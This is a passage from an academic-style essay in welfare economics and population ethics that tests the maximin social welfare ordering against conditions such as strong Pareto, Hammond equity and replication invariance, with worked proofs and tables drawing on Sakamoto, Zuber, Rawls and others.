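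One of Sakamoto's own orderings illustrates this. It applies an increasing function with an upper limit to the sum of everyone's welfare, then adds the geometric mean of their welfare levels, which is set to zero if anyone is at or below zero. This ordering meets the other five conditions and strong Pareto. It also ranks adding good lives strictly above adding bad ones. If someone at −3 is already there, adding a person at 5 gives a sum of 2, and adding a person at −1 gives a sum of −4. So an ordering can meet the five conditions without having maximin's ties between good and bad additions. Sakamoto still rejects this ordering because adding a single person at zero could ruin a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people, an objection that also applies to maximin.

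### A control test

To judge how much these results support maximin, we can compare it with the ordering on which all profiles are equally good. That ordering meets every condition that a tie can satisfy, including the one about adding a person at zero, which maximin fails. It also meets extended continuity, because it ranks every profile at least as high as every other.

| Condition | What it requires | Maximin | All-equal ordering |
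|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | tie | meets | meets |
| Existence of a critical level | tie for some profile | meets | meets |
| Weak Pareto | strict ranking | meets | fails |
| Minimal increasing | strict ranking | meets | fails |
| Restricted dominance | strict ranking | meets | fails |
| Pigou-Dalton transfer | at least as good | strict only if the receiver alone was worst-off | meets by a tie |
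| Minimal equity | at least as good | strict if there was any inequality | meets by a tie |
| Extended continuity | no jumps | meets | meets |
| Replication invariance | copying changes no ranking | meets | meets |
| Avoiding the repugnant conclusion | at least as good | strict | meets by a tie |
| Avoiding the weak repugnant conclusion | at least as good | strict | meets by a tie |
| Avoiding the sadistic conclusion | at least as good | tie if someone is already as badly off as the worst-off newcomer | meets by a tie |
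| Avoiding the weak sadistic conclusion | at least as good | tie if someone is already as badly off as the worst-off newcomer | meets by a tie |
| Adding a person at zero | at least as good after some gain | fails | meets by a tie |

Maximin meets 13 of the 14 conditions and the all-equal ordering meets 11. Each meets five of the six conditions in Sakamoto's first theorem.

The scores also depend on how we divide up the conditions and which ones we include. Weak Pareto implies minimal increasing, Pigou-Dalton transfer implies minimal equity, and avoiding the weak repugnant conclusion implies avoiding the original one. If we drop the three implied conditions, the scores are 10 and 9 out of 11. Minimal aggregation is not in the table, and maximin would fail it.

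Replacing "at least as good" with "better" gives a more informative test. Six conditions in the table use "at least as good", leaving aside the condition about zero, which maximin fails anyway. The all-equal ordering fails all six strict versions. Maximin meets the strict versions of minimal equity (for unequal distributions) and of the conditions against the two repugnant conclusions, but fails those of Pigou-Dalton transfer and of the conditions against the two sadistic conclusions. Sakamoto's "barely" is therefore fair for the three conditions whose strict versions maximin fails, but wrong for the other three, where maximin gives much more than they require.

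The number of conditions an ordering meets does not show whether it is acceptable. Sakamoto rejects his own ordering with the geometric mean, although it meets all his standard conditions, including strong Pareto. If a single ordering meets a set of conditions, however, those conditions are compatible. The all-equal ordering meets only conditions that never require a strict ranking, so it can prove only that those are compatible. The conditions maximin meets include weak Pareto, which does require strict rankings, and no impossibility theorem can follow from these conditions alone.

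## Arguments that lead to maximin

A stronger case for maximin starts from a few conditions that seem reasonable and proves that only maximin meets all of them. Economists have found several such proofs. The main ones apply only to comparisons between populations of equal size, so they leave open how much population size matters.

### Hammond equity

The oldest of these arguments uses Hammond equity, a condition that the economist Peter Hammond introduced in 1976. Suppose a change affects only two people. The worse-off person gains, the better-off person loses, and the first is still the worse off of the two. Hammond equity requires the new profile to be at least as good as the old one.

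Pigou-Dalton transfer applies only when the receiver gains exactly what the giver loses, while Hammond equity also applies when the gain and loss differ, however large the difference. For example, Hammond equity ranks (1.01, 1.02) at least as high as (1, 1,000), although the first person gains only 0.01 and the second loses almost 999.

Bosmans and Ooghe (2013) report in *A characterization of maximin* that Hammond later argued his condition is demanding only if we can compare the sizes of gains and losses between people. If only comparisons of levels are meaningful, there is no fact about whether the second person's loss is larger than the first person's gain. This is a good reply for someone who is agnostic about such sizes, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that falling from an excellent life to a poor one is plainly a bigger change than a slight improvement in a poor life.

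Egalitarians also have a reason to doubt Hammond equity, because it can favour the more unequal of two profiles. In a variant of an example by Bosmans and Ooghe, (10, 100, 1,000, 1,000) becomes (11, 12, 1,000, 1,000). Hammond equity ranks the new profile at least as high. But the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is zero under complete equality, rises from about 0.46 to 0.49, because the second person has fallen far behind the two at the top.

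Bosmans and Ooghe therefore use a weaker version, which applies only when one person is worst off and all the others are equally well off, both before and after the change. In such cases, narrowing the gap between that person and the rest always reduces inequality. They prove that maximin is the only ordering of equal-sized populations that meets this weaker version, anonymity, continuity and weak Pareto. Maximin is therefore also the only one that meets the original condition and the other three. Miyagishima (2010), in *A characterization of the maximin social ordering*, had already given a similar result without anonymity, but Bosmans and Ooghe point out that it is correct only for complete orderings.

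The proof is short. To show that (2, 2, 2) is better than (1, 50, 90), for instance, we can go through two intermediate profiles:

(2, 2, 2) ≻ (1.5, 1.8, 1.8) ≽ (1.2, 100, 100) ≻ (1, 50, 90).

The first and last rankings follow from weak Pareto, and the middle one from the weak version of Hammond equity. A similar chain exists whenever one profile has a higher minimum than another. But accepting the middle ranking already means accepting most of the conclusion, since two people fall from 100 to 1.8 so that a third can gain 0.3. Someone who doubts that the worst-off should have absolute priority has little reason to accept that ranking.

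Hammond proved that leximin is the only ordering that meets anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. So the equity condition gives priority to the worst-off in both the leximin and maximin theorems, and the other conditions determine which of the two orderings follows.

It also depends on how we state the equity condition. Zuber requires the new profile to be strictly better. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) calls this strict form strong equity and uses Hammond's name only for the form that requires "at least as good". Leximin meets both forms. Maximin fails the strict form, as it fails the strict version of Pigou-Dalton transfer, because it ignores changes that leave the lowest level unchanged.

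Hammond equity also doesn't imply that it is good for people to be better off. *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* (Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes 2017) connects it with two opposite orderings, leximin and antileximax. Antileximax compares the best-off first and ranks a profile higher if they have less. Of the two, only leximin satisfies the condition that a gain for someone is an improvement. In the argument for maximin, weak Pareto plays the role of this condition. Without it, we could rank profiles by how small the gap is between the best-off and the worst-off, which would make (1, 1) as good as (50, 50).

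### Zuber's premises

Zuber notes that many people consider Hammond equity too extreme, and derives maximin from conditions that look milder. According to his Theorem 1, an ordering ranks populations of equal size by maximin if and only if it meets the Suppes-Sen principle, consistency, continuity and either of two limits on sacrifice.

The Suppes-Sen principle combines anonymity with a weak efficiency condition. To apply it, we list the levels in each profile from lowest to highest and compare them position by position. If every level in one list is at least as high as its counterpart in the other, its profile is at least as good, and if every level is higher, it is better. For example, (3, 6, 10) is better than (9, 2, 5), because 3, 6 and 10 exceed 2, 5 and 9 respectively. Zuber's version doesn't require a strict ranking when only some of the levels are higher. If it did, it would include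 strong Pareto, and maximin would fail it.

Consistency concerns populations divided into two groups. If each group's profile is at least as good in one outcome as in another, the combined profile is also at least as good in the first outcome. If each group's profile is better in the first outcome, the combined profile is also better there. The condition allows a tie if one group's profile is better and the other's is equally good, so maximin meets it despite failing utility independence.

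Consistency implies replication invariance. If one profile is at least as good as another, we can combine copies of each, one pair at a time, and the ranking will stay the same.

Zuber's limits on sacrifice concern conflicts between generations. One limit covers a rich future, where the present generation is the worst-off and many future generations are equally well off. It requires that, for any gain α to one worst-off person, some smaller loss β to each other person is acceptable, however many others there are, provided that she ends up no better off than they do. If a loss of 0.1 is acceptable for a gain of 1, then raising one person from 2 to 3 justifies lowering a billion people from 100 to 99.9. Conversely, we shouldn't take one unit from a poor generation to give 0.1 to each of many richer ones.

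This condition is much weaker than Hammond equity, because the loss to each better-off person can be tiny compared with the gain. Zuber grants that it is still strong, but shows that it follows from a weaker one if multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number never changes the ranking.

In the limit for a long future, one person is better off and many people are equally badly off. There must be some loss γ and some number k such that the better-off person should accept a loss of up to γ whenever at least k worse-off people gain and she remains at least as well off as they are. If γ is 1 and k is 1,000, someone at 100 should accept a fall to 99 so that a thousand people at 5 can gain.

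However, the limit for a long future sets no minimum gain. Those thousand people might gain a millionth of a unit each, a thousandth in total. The cap on the loss also has no effect, because we can split a loss of 90 into ninety losses of 1, split a gain of 0.001 into ninety smaller gains, and apply the condition ninety times. The person at 100 should then fall to 10 so that each of the thousand can gain 0.001. For large groups this is about as demanding as Hammond equity, so Zuber's argument from the limit for a rich future is more persuasive.

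### The proof for a rich future

Suppose again that a loss of 0.1 is acceptable for a gain of 1. We want to show that (4, 4) is better than (1, 99), even though one person loses 95 and the other gains 3.

The Suppes-Sen principle implies that (4, 4) is better than (3, 3), and that (2, 100) is better than (1, 99). So to show that (4, 4) is better than (1, 99), it is enough to show that (3, 3) is at least as good as (2, 100).

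1. Copy (2, 100) a thousand times. There are now a thousand people at 2 and a thousand at 100.
2. Raise one person from 2 to 3 and lower everyone at 100 by 0.097. The limit on sacrifice applies to the group made up of this person and the thousand better-off people, so the change leaves that group's profile at least as good. The other 999 people at 2 are unaffected, so by consistency the whole profile is at least as good too.
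3. Do the same for each of the others at 2. By transitivity, the final profile is at least as good as the one we started with.

| People raised so far | People who started at 2 | People who started at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all at 2 | all at 100 |
| 1 | 1 at 3, 999 at 2 | all at 99.903 |
| 500 | 500 at 3, 500 at 2 | all at 51.5 |
| 1,000 | all at 3 | all at 3 |

4. Everyone is now at 3, so the final profile consists of a thousand copies of (3, 3). By replication invariance, (3, 3) is at least as good as (2, 100).

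Each better-off person lost less than a tenth of a unit at each step, but 97 in total. Undoing the copying then implies that one person should lose 97 so that another can gain 1. The proof still works if the acceptable loss is smaller. If it were 0.001, we would need about a hundred times as many copies. The same method shows that any profile with a higher minimum is better than any profile of the same size with a lower one.

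For the limit on sacrifice for a long future, we make enough copies that at least k people are badly off. We then lower the better-off people to the level of the badly off one at a time, raising that level slightly with each step.

### Fleurbaey and Tungodden's dilemma

Zuber's argument for a rich future resembles an earlier one by Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010). They use "the tyranny of aggregation" to describe letting tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. Anyone who rejects this and accepts replication invariance has to accept maximin. Maximin leads to the tyranny of non-aggregation, in which a tiny gain to one badly-off person outweighs substantial losses for any number of others.

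An example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon shows why people want to deny that small benefits to many people can outweigh severe harm to one. Sakamoto (2025) quotes it in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*. After an accident in a television station's transmitter room, Jones has a mashed hand and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To rescue him, we would have to interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we shouldn't wait until the match is over, no matter how many people are watching.

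Yet most people also want to allow some aggregation. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne illustrate the conflict with numbers. Suppose that raising a worst-off person from 0 to 3 justifies a loss of 1 for each of any number of people who stay above 80. Suppose also that in a group of five, it is better for one person to lose 3 if the other four gain 100 each. Then (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100).

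A hundred copies of the better profile contain a hundred people at 0 and four hundred at 200. If we raise the hundred to 3 one at a time, each time lowering all four hundred others by 1, we end up with a hundred copies of the profile that was supposed to be worse. Each step is an improvement, so by transitivity and replication invariance the supposedly worse profile is better, which is a contradiction.

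Maximin avoids the contradiction by rejecting the judgment about the group of five, while total utilitarianism rejects the judgment that the number of better-off people makes no difference.

### What a critic can reject

The crucial part of Zuber's limit for a rich future is that the acceptable loss doesn't depend on how many people bear it. Total utilitarianism meets all his other conditions, but the loss it accepts per person shrinks as more people bear it. With a thousand people at 100, a total utilitarian would lower each of them by at most 0.001 to raise one person from 2 to 3. After a thousand such steps, each of them would have lost 1 rather than 97, and the result would be copies of (3, 99), which has the same total as (2, 100). A critic can block the argument by rejecting this part of the premise, but would then have to accept that enough television viewers could outweigh Jones.

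A more moderate critic could argue for protecting the worst-off only if they are poor in absolute terms. Zuber's limit applies at every level of welfare, even when one person has a superb life and millions of others have slightly better ones. Fleurbaey and colleagues acknowledge that giving her priority over all of them may seem implausible. They describe orderings that first compare the total amount by which people fall below a poverty line and use a weighted sum of everyone's welfare only to break ties. Under these orderings, no losses to people who stay above the line can outweigh a gain to someone below it.

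But these orderings still add up gains and losses among the poor. If the line is at 10 and we add the shortfalls, the total is 10 in (1, 9) and 16 in (2, 2), so (1, 9) is better, whereas maximin ranks (2, 2) higher. These orderings meet replication invariance and strong Pareto, so protecting the poor from aggregation doesn't by itself lead to maximin. But they are not continuous, and they give absolute priority to anyone just below the line over everyone above it.

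Another option is to reject replication invariance, and with it consistency. Rank-discounting, which Asheim and Zuber favour, does this. Sakamoto explains that under replication invariance, one person's influence on a population's representative welfare must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the population size n grows. A badly-off person can then outweigh any number of others only if her welfare has absolute priority. Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance compelling, but concede that a given degree of inequality might seem more alarming in a larger population because more people are badly off.

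Sakamoto proposes a different ordering, which combines average welfare with the total shortfall below a poverty line and changes the weights as the population grows. It protects a badly-off person from being sacrificed for small gains to any number of rich people, but allows large enough gains to a large enough share of the population to outweigh a small loss to her. He admits that it can permit much worse trade-offs. With one choice of weights, it can rank a change as an improvement when one person falls from 0 to −100 and everyone else in a huge population rises from 100 to 200.

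Sakamoto proves that the contradiction returns even without replication invariance if a fixed number of large gains can always outweigh one small loss. Suppose that a gain of 3 to a worst-off person justifies a loss of 1 to any number of rich people, and that a gain of 50 to each of ten people justifies a loss of 1 to anyone. Start with 51 people at 5 and 2,040 at 200.

Raising the 51 poor people to 8, one at a time, lowers all the rich people to 149. Each later step takes 1 from a poor person and gives 50 to each of ten rich people, until each poor person has lost 4 and each rich person has gained 50 once. The poor end up at 4 and the rich at 199. Everyone is worse off than at the start, yet each step was supposed to leave things at least as good, which contradicts weak Pareto. An ordering can avoid this only if the number of people who must gain grows with the population, as it does in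 Sakamoto's ordering.

Finally, a critic could reject transitivity. Fleurbaey and colleagues discuss a view they trace to Scanlon and the philosopher Thomas Nagel, on which we compare two outcomes by the strongest complaint anyone has in each. If we measure complaints by differences in the square root of welfare, (1, 1, 15) is better than (1, 0, 17), which is better than (0, 0, 25), which is better than (1, 1, 15). This view allows some aggregation and protects the worst-off, but its rankings form a cycle, so it cannot give an ordering.

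### From priority to indifference

Without continuity, Zuber's argument shows that a profile with a higher minimum is better, but not that profiles with the same minimum are equally good. Leximin also meets the Suppes-Sen principle, consistency and both limits on sacrifice, but it ranks (1, 99) above (1, 1).

If the worst-off have priority, so that a profile with a higher minimum is always better, continuity implies that gains which leave the minimum unchanged do not make a profile better. Profiles just above (1, 1), such as (1.001, 1.001), are better than (1, 99) because their minimums are higher, so by continuity (1, 1) is at least as good as (1, 99). By the Suppes-Sen principle, (1, 99) is also at least as good as (1, 1). The two profiles are therefore equally good, even though the second person has 98 more units in (1, 99).

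Concern for the worst-off doesn't support ranking (1, 99) and (1, 1) as equally good. Zuber's limits on sacrifice justify losses only when someone worse off gains, and nobody gains if (1, 99) becomes (1, 1). The tie comes from continuity, which is appealing because small measurement errors shouldn't matter much. But anyone who accepts strong Pareto has to give up either continuity or absolute priority for the worst-off, and a critic could choose to keep continuity.

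Sakamoto's 2025 paper confirms the importance of this choice by proving that, for populations of equal size, only leximin satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, replication invariance and a limit on sacrifice much like Zuber's. So the moral arguments for putting the worst-off first, whether they start from Hammond equity or from limits on sacrifice, support leximin at least as well as they support maximin.

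## How maximin fails strong Pareto

Suppose three people have the welfare levels (1, 2, 2). If the second and third people rise to 100, the profile becomes (1, 100, 100). Two people gain and nobody loses, so the change is an improvement according to strong Pareto. Maximin ranks the two profiles as equally good because the lowest level is 1 in both.

### Whose gains count

Maximin fails strong Pareto however large the population is. If one person is at 1 and ten billion others are at 2, maximin ranks the outcome the same whether the ten billion stay at 2, fall to 1.5 or rise to 100. Their losses affect the ranking only if at least one of them falls below 1.

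Economists use the same kind of ranking for goods that are useful only in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes. A hundred right shoes are no better than one if you have only one left shoe. Maximin treats different people's welfare in this way, even though a life at 100 is excellent for the person living it, however the worst-off fare.

Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020) point out in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being* that, under maximin, a gain for one person alone makes a population better only if she is strictly worse off than everyone else. In (1, 1, 100), two people share the lowest level. Raising one of them to 50 gives (1, 50, 100), which maximin ranks no higher, even though the gain goes to one of the worst-off. Maximin does rank (1.1, 1.1, 100) higher than (1, 1, 100), because both of them gain.

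The failure also affects more real choices than three-person examples suggest. A profile lists everyone who ever lives, so the worst-off person may be long dead. If she is, nothing we do now can raise the lowest level. Maximin then ranks all the outcomes open to us as equally good, provided that nobody in them has a worse life than hers. On maximin, curing a disease that would otherwise kill millions of children would then make the world no better, unless one of those children would have had the worst life in history without the cure.

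### Five efficiency conditions

Strong Pareto is the most demanding of five conditions that require an ordering to respond to gains and losses. Another of the five is the first half of strong Pareto, which Asheim and Zuber call monotonicity.

| Condition | Change | Required ranking | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal increasing | everyone moves from one common level to a higher one | better | (5, 5, 5) to (6, 6, 6) |
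| Weak Pareto | everyone gains | better | (1, 2, 100) to (2, 3, 101) |
| Monotonicity | nobody loses | at least as good | (1, 2, 2) to (1, 100, 100) |
| Restricted dominance | one person falls below a common level | worse | (5, 5, 5) to (4, 5, 5) |
| Strong Pareto | nobody loses and someone gains | better | (1, 2, 2) to (1, 100, 100) |

Maximin meets all of these except strong Pareto, which implies the other four.

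These four conditions cannot be ranked in a single order of strength. Weak Pareto implies minimal increasing, but minimal increasing does not imply weak Pareto. For example, an ordering that takes the average level and subtracts the gap between the highest and lowest levels meets minimal increasing, yet it ranks (0, 0) above (1, 10), because the first scores 0 and the second −3.5. The ordering on which all profiles are equally good meets monotonicity but none of the others. Monotonicity and restricted dominance together imply minimal increasing. For example, (5, 5, 5) is better than (3, 5, 5) by restricted dominance, and (3, 5, 5) is at least as good as (3, 3, 3) by monotonicity, so (5, 5, 5) is better than (3, 3, 3).

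Strong Pareto is much stronger than restricted dominance, since it counts gains to anyone. Maximin goes only slightly beyond restricted dominance, by also counting gains to a sole worst-off person when the others are at different levels.

With infinitely many people, strong Pareto conflicts with a demanding form of impartiality, on which every rearrangement of a list of wellbeing levels is equally good. This is a good reason not to require strong Pareto. Suppose the levels run 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. Since infinitely many people are at each level, we can rearrange them to run 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Strong Pareto ranks the second list higher, because one entry has risen and none has fallen, but impartiality ranks the two lists equally. Asheim and colleagues keep this form of impartiality and weaken strong Pareto.

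The conflict between impartiality and strong Pareto in infinite populations gives maximin little support, because maximin ignores more gains than impartiality requires. Suppose that one person is at 1, another is at 2 and infinitely many are at 100. Maximin does not count a gain to the person at 2 as an improvement, but Asheim and colleagues describe an impartial ordering that does. In finite populations there is no conflict, since total utilitarianism is impartial and meets strong Pareto.

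In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden considers a condition stronger than strong Pareto, on which one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and "not worse" for everyone else. This condition is more demanding if two lives can be on a par, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not exactly equal in value. Hedden argues that the stronger condition produces cycles and is therefore false. This argument gives no reason to doubt strong Pareto for profiles, because "not worse" and "at least as good" mean the same thing when numbers represent people's welfare.

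### Dominated profiles

One profile dominates another if nobody is worse off in the first and someone is better off. Maximin never ranks a dominated profile above the one that dominates it. The same is true of every ordering that meets weak Pareto and continuity, as we can show with the opening example.

1. Give everyone in (1, 100, 100) an extra 0.1. Everyone in (1.1, 100.1, 100.1) is better off than in (1, 2, 2), so weak Pareto ranks it higher.
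2. The same is true if the extra amount is 0.01, 0.001 or any other positive number.
3. As the extra amount shrinks, these profiles approach (1, 100, 100). By continuity, (1, 100, 100) is at least as good as (1, 2, 2).

The argument works for any two profiles of the same size if nobody is worse off in the first than in the second, so weak Pareto and continuity imply monotonicity. But continuity preserves only "at least as good" in the limit. Although each profile in the sequence is strictly better than (1, 2, 2), their limit, (1, 100, 100), may only tie with it.

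Bosmans and Öztürk (2021), in *Laissez-faire versus Pareto*, use the same method to prove that weak Pareto and continuity imply Pareto indifference, the condition that two outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. Their outcomes record what people would have earned without taxation as well as what they end up with, so two outcomes can differ even if everyone is equally well off in both. With profiles, Pareto indifference holds automatically, because two outcomes with the same welfare levels have the same profile. Bosmans and Öztürk note that their proof needs neither completeness nor transitivity, and the proof of monotonicity doesn't need them either.

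Maximin can permit a wasteful choice but never requires one. If (1, 2, 2) and (1, 100, 100) are the only options, it ranks both as best, so someone who follows it may pick either.

A separate rule of choice can prevent the waste by requiring us to choose, from the options that maximin ranks as best, one that no other option dominates. If the number of options is finite, at least one such option exists, because anything that dominates a best option has at least as high a minimum and so is also among the best.

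Building this rule into the ranking itself is harder. Suppose we call a profile better when it dominates another with the same minimum, and leave all of maximin's other ties in place. Then (1, 4, 4) ties with both (1, 3, 100) and (1, 2, 100), since it neither dominates nor is dominated by either of them. By transitivity, (1, 3, 100) ties with (1, 2, 100), even though (1, 3, 100) dominates (1, 2, 100). To meet strong Pareto, an ordering has to break many ties between profiles that do not dominate each other, as leximin does by comparing the second worst-off.

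### Three conditions that conflict

No ordering can give the worst-off absolute priority, be continuous and meet strong Pareto. Absolute priority and continuity together make (1, 1) at least as good as (1, 99), as we saw with Zuber's argument, but strong Pareto ranks (1, 99) higher.

An ordering can meet any two of strong Pareto, continuity and absolute priority, but not all three. Maximin gives up strong Pareto, leximin gives up continuity, and total utilitarianism gives up absolute priority. So no version of maximin can keep the other two conditions and also count every gain that harms no one as an improvement. Sakamoto's objection has force only if strong Pareto matters more than the condition we would have to give up for it.

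The contradiction depends on an extreme kind of priority, on which any gain to the worst-off, however tiny, outweighs any loss to others. Suppose we require this only for gains of at least 0.01 to the lowest level. We could then rank profiles by their lowest level plus a bonus that rises continuously with average welfare but stays strictly between 0 and 0.01. This ordering is continuous. It meets strong Pareto, because if someone gains and nobody loses, the average rises and the minimum does not fall. It also ranks (1.01, 2) above (1, 100), because the lowest level is 0.01 higher in the first profile and the bonuses differ by less than that.

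The ordering is contrived, and I would not expect anyone to defend the figure of 0.01.

It shows, though, that strong Pareto and continuity are compatible with a very nearly absolute priority. Unlike maximin, the ordering requires a meaningful measure of how large a gain is.

Without such a measure, strong Pareto is much harder to meet. If only comparisons of levels are meaningful, relabelling the numbers without changing their order should leave the ranking unchanged. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) calls this requirement information invariance. No continuous ordering that meets it can meet strong Pareto, whether or not the ordering favours the worst-off. The possible rankings of (1.5, 2) and (1, 100) show why.

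- Suppose that (1.5, 2) is at least as good. Relabelling 1.5 as 1.01 or 1.001 keeps all the levels in the same order, so (1.001, 2) is also at least as good as (1, 100). By continuity, so is (1, 2), which contradicts strong Pareto.
- Suppose instead that (1, 100) is better. Relabelling 1.5 as 1.99, 1.999 and so on shows, by continuity, that (1, 100) is at least as good as (2, 2). We can then relabel 100 as 2.1, 2.01 and so on, which makes (1, 2) at least as good as (2, 2). This also contradicts strong Pareto.

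This is a better defence of maximin than any appeal to the moral importance of the worst-off. Anyone who believes that we can compare levels but not the sizes of gains, and who insists on continuity, must accept violations of strong Pareto. But the first belief weakens the case for continuity. Much of the appeal of continuity is that small differences in welfare should not matter too much, and someone who doubts that the sizes of differences are meaningful has less reason to care about that.

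Cato and Chung, in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, suggest thinking of continuity as a formal expression of Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike and different cases differently. Maximin follows the first half of the principle closely, since it ranks the nearly identical profiles (1, 2) and (1.001, 2) close together. It does badly on the second half, since it treats (1, 2) and (1, 100) as equal even though they are very different for the second person.

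### When weak Pareto leads to strong Pareto

Maximin meets weak Pareto but fails strong Pareto, so the two principles are not always equivalent. Some economists have argued that the difference is slight. Suzumura (2001), in *Pareto principles from inch to Ell*, shows that the main versions of the Pareto principle are equivalent under mild conditions, including that people can be compensated with money. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, cites this result for the claim that they are all equivalent "under mild assumptions including continuity".

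Weak Pareto and continuity do not together imply strong Pareto, because maximin meets both but fails strong Pareto. Adding the possibility of compensation to weak Pareto is not enough by itself either. Suppose for simplicity that money and welfare are the same thing. We could turn (1, 100, 100) into (3, 99, 99) by taking one unit from each of the two better-off people and giving both units to the first. Everyone is better off in (3, 99, 99) than in (1, 2, 2), so weak Pareto ranks it higher. To conclude that (1, 100, 100) is also better than (1, 2, 2), we would need (1, 100, 100) to be at least as good as (3, 99, 99), but maximin ranks it lower.

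Compensation makes the failure less important in practice. If (3, 99, 99) is available, a planner who follows maximin will choose it over both tied profiles. The waste remains possible only when the better-off cannot pass any of their gains to the worst-off person, for example because that person is dead.

Other results derive strong Pareto from weak Pareto with the help of a further principle. Bosmans and Öztürk do so with a libertarian principle about income, on which redistribution that moves people away from their market incomes, while leaving the total unchanged, makes things worse. Here is how it makes (1, 4) better than (1, 2), with the numbers now standing for incomes after tax:

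(1, 4) ≻ (0.5, 3.5) ≻ (1.5, 2.5) ≻ (1, 2).

The first and last rankings follow from weak Pareto. The middle one follows from the libertarian principle if (0.5, 3.5) is what the two people would earn in the market. Bosmans and Öztürk prove that any ordering that meets both conditions must rank a higher total income above a lower one, which implies strong Pareto. Maximin is incompatible with the middle ranking, which places the profile with the lower minimum above the other.

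The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 how assumptions about choices under risk can lead to adding up people's utilities. Blackorby and colleagues prove a version of his theorem in which everyone agrees on the probabilities, and both individuals and society rank uncertain prospects by expected utility. If the social ranking also depends only on people's expected welfare, anonymity and weak Pareto make it utilitarian, so it meets strong Pareto too. Anonymity is needed because a ranking that followed only one person's expected welfare would meet weak Pareto but fail strong Pareto.

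Maximin does not satisfy all of these assumptions. Suppose a coin toss will lead to either (0, 10) or (10, 0), so each of two people has an expected level of 5. The alternative is (4, 4) for certain. Weak Pareto, applied to expected levels, favours the coin toss. Maximin favours (4, 4) if we apply it to the final outcomes, because someone ends up at 0 however the coin lands. If we apply it to expected levels instead, it favours the toss, but then it ranks the toss above both of its possible results, which an expected-utility ranking can never do. Supporters of maximin therefore have to reject part of this framework, whatever their view of strong Pareto.

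### Rawls's chain connection and lexical principle

Rawls discussed the conflict with efficiency in *A Theory of Justice*. He considered the prospects of social groups, measured by goods such as income and opportunities, rather than the lifetime welfare of individuals. He assumed chain connection, which means that if an advantage for the best-off group improves the prospects of the worst-off, it also improves the prospects of the groups in between. For example, if higher rewards for entrepreneurs benefit unskilled workers, they will benefit semi-skilled workers too.

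If chain connection holds, raising the lowest level tends to help many others too, which makes maximin look more generous. But maximin can still violate strong Pareto, because chain connection applies only to changes that benefit the worst-off. The violations arise when others gain and the worst-off don't, as in the move from (1, 2, 2) to (1, 100, 100).

Rawls recognised this and discussed a second assumption, called close-knitness. In a close-knit society, no group's prospects can change without changing the prospects of every other group. Any feasible change that helped someone and harmed nobody would have to help everyone, including the worst-off, so it would be an improvement under maximin. For example, the profiles (1, 2, 2) and (1, 100, 100) could not both be feasible.

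Close-knitness is somewhat plausible for a single society with a shared economy and tax system, but hardly plausible for a list of everyone who ever lives, because a medieval peasant's welfare does not depend on what happens to people born five centuries later. A social welfare ordering also has to rank every pair of profiles, including pairs no society will ever have to choose between, so facts about what is feasible cannot show that it ranks them correctly.

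For societies that are not close-knit, Rawls described a lexical difference principle, an idea he credited to Amartya Sen. This principle applies leximin to social groups. We first make the worst-off group as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off. Rawls used the simpler difference principle because he expected that the lexical version would seldom be needed. He thought that when the better-off stand to gain a lot, there will usually be some way to help the worst-off as well.

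That expectation resembles the argument from compensation and has the same limits. More importantly, the lexical principle counts a gain to the better-off as an improvement if it comes without a loss to anyone worse off, which plain maximin must deny. Rawls used the simpler principle for convenience, and his reasons for doing so do not support ranking (1, 2, 2) and (1, 100, 100) as equally good.

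### Gains to the better-off and levelling down

A bolder defence would accept the tie and deny that it is a fault. On this view, justice concerns the claims of people who are badly off, and someone who already has more than others has no claim of justice to a further gain. The two profiles would then be equally just.

Even if two populations are equally just, it doesn't follow that they are equally good. A gain to people who are already well off might do nothing for justice and still make the world better. Blackorby and colleagues investigate a conception that doesn't separate justice from goodness, on which "a just society is a good society". Defenders of maximin who accept this conception have to explain why large benefits to people who aren't the worst off don't make a society better. If they reject it, they can keep maximin as a theory of justice, but they will need a different ordering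 to say how good populations are.

The defence also fits maximin poorly. If one of the two people at 1 in (1, 1, 100) rises to 50, maximin gives her gain no weight, because the other remains at 1. Yet she was among the worst-off, so she had a claim if the worst-off do. Nor does the defence explain why a gain to someone at −9 should have no weight when the worst-off person is at −10. Giving weaker claims to the better-off would not justify these ties, since even a weak claim should decide the matter when nobody has a competing claim.

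The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a related difficulty for egalitarians, the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then reducing the better-off to the level of the worst-off is an improvement in one respect, even though it benefits nobody. Levelling down (1, 100, 100) gives (1, 1, 1), so two people lose 99 units each. Many people find it hard to believe that this is better in any way.

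Maximin ranks the levelled profile as equal to the original, not better, so the objection does not apply to it directly. The objection does apply to the ordering that subtracts the gap between the highest and lowest levels from the average, which gives (1, 1, 1) a score of 1 and (1, 100, 100) a score of −32. Monotonicity rules out that ranking. But maximin does not count the levelling as a loss either, and a critic can reasonably complain that it should, since it destroys 198 units of welfare for no one's benefit.

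Maximin even recommends the levelling if it helps the worst-off slightly. But this objection, like Arrhenius's, is to giving the worst-off absolute priority, so it applies equally to leximin.

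## The impossibility theorem that needs strong Pareto

Sakamoto's remark about maximin comes just after his main impossibility theorem, Theorem 6, which says that no social welfare ordering can meet all six of these conditions:

- strong Pareto;
- extended continuity;
- minimal equity, on which giving everyone the average level never makes a profile worse;
- weak existence of critical levels, on which at least one profile stays equally good when one person joins it at some level;
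- avoiding the weak repugnant conclusion, so that at no positive level can enough people outweigh every population of good lives;
- avoiding the weak sadistic conclusion, so that if one group is better than another on its own, adding it to a population is never worse than adding the other.

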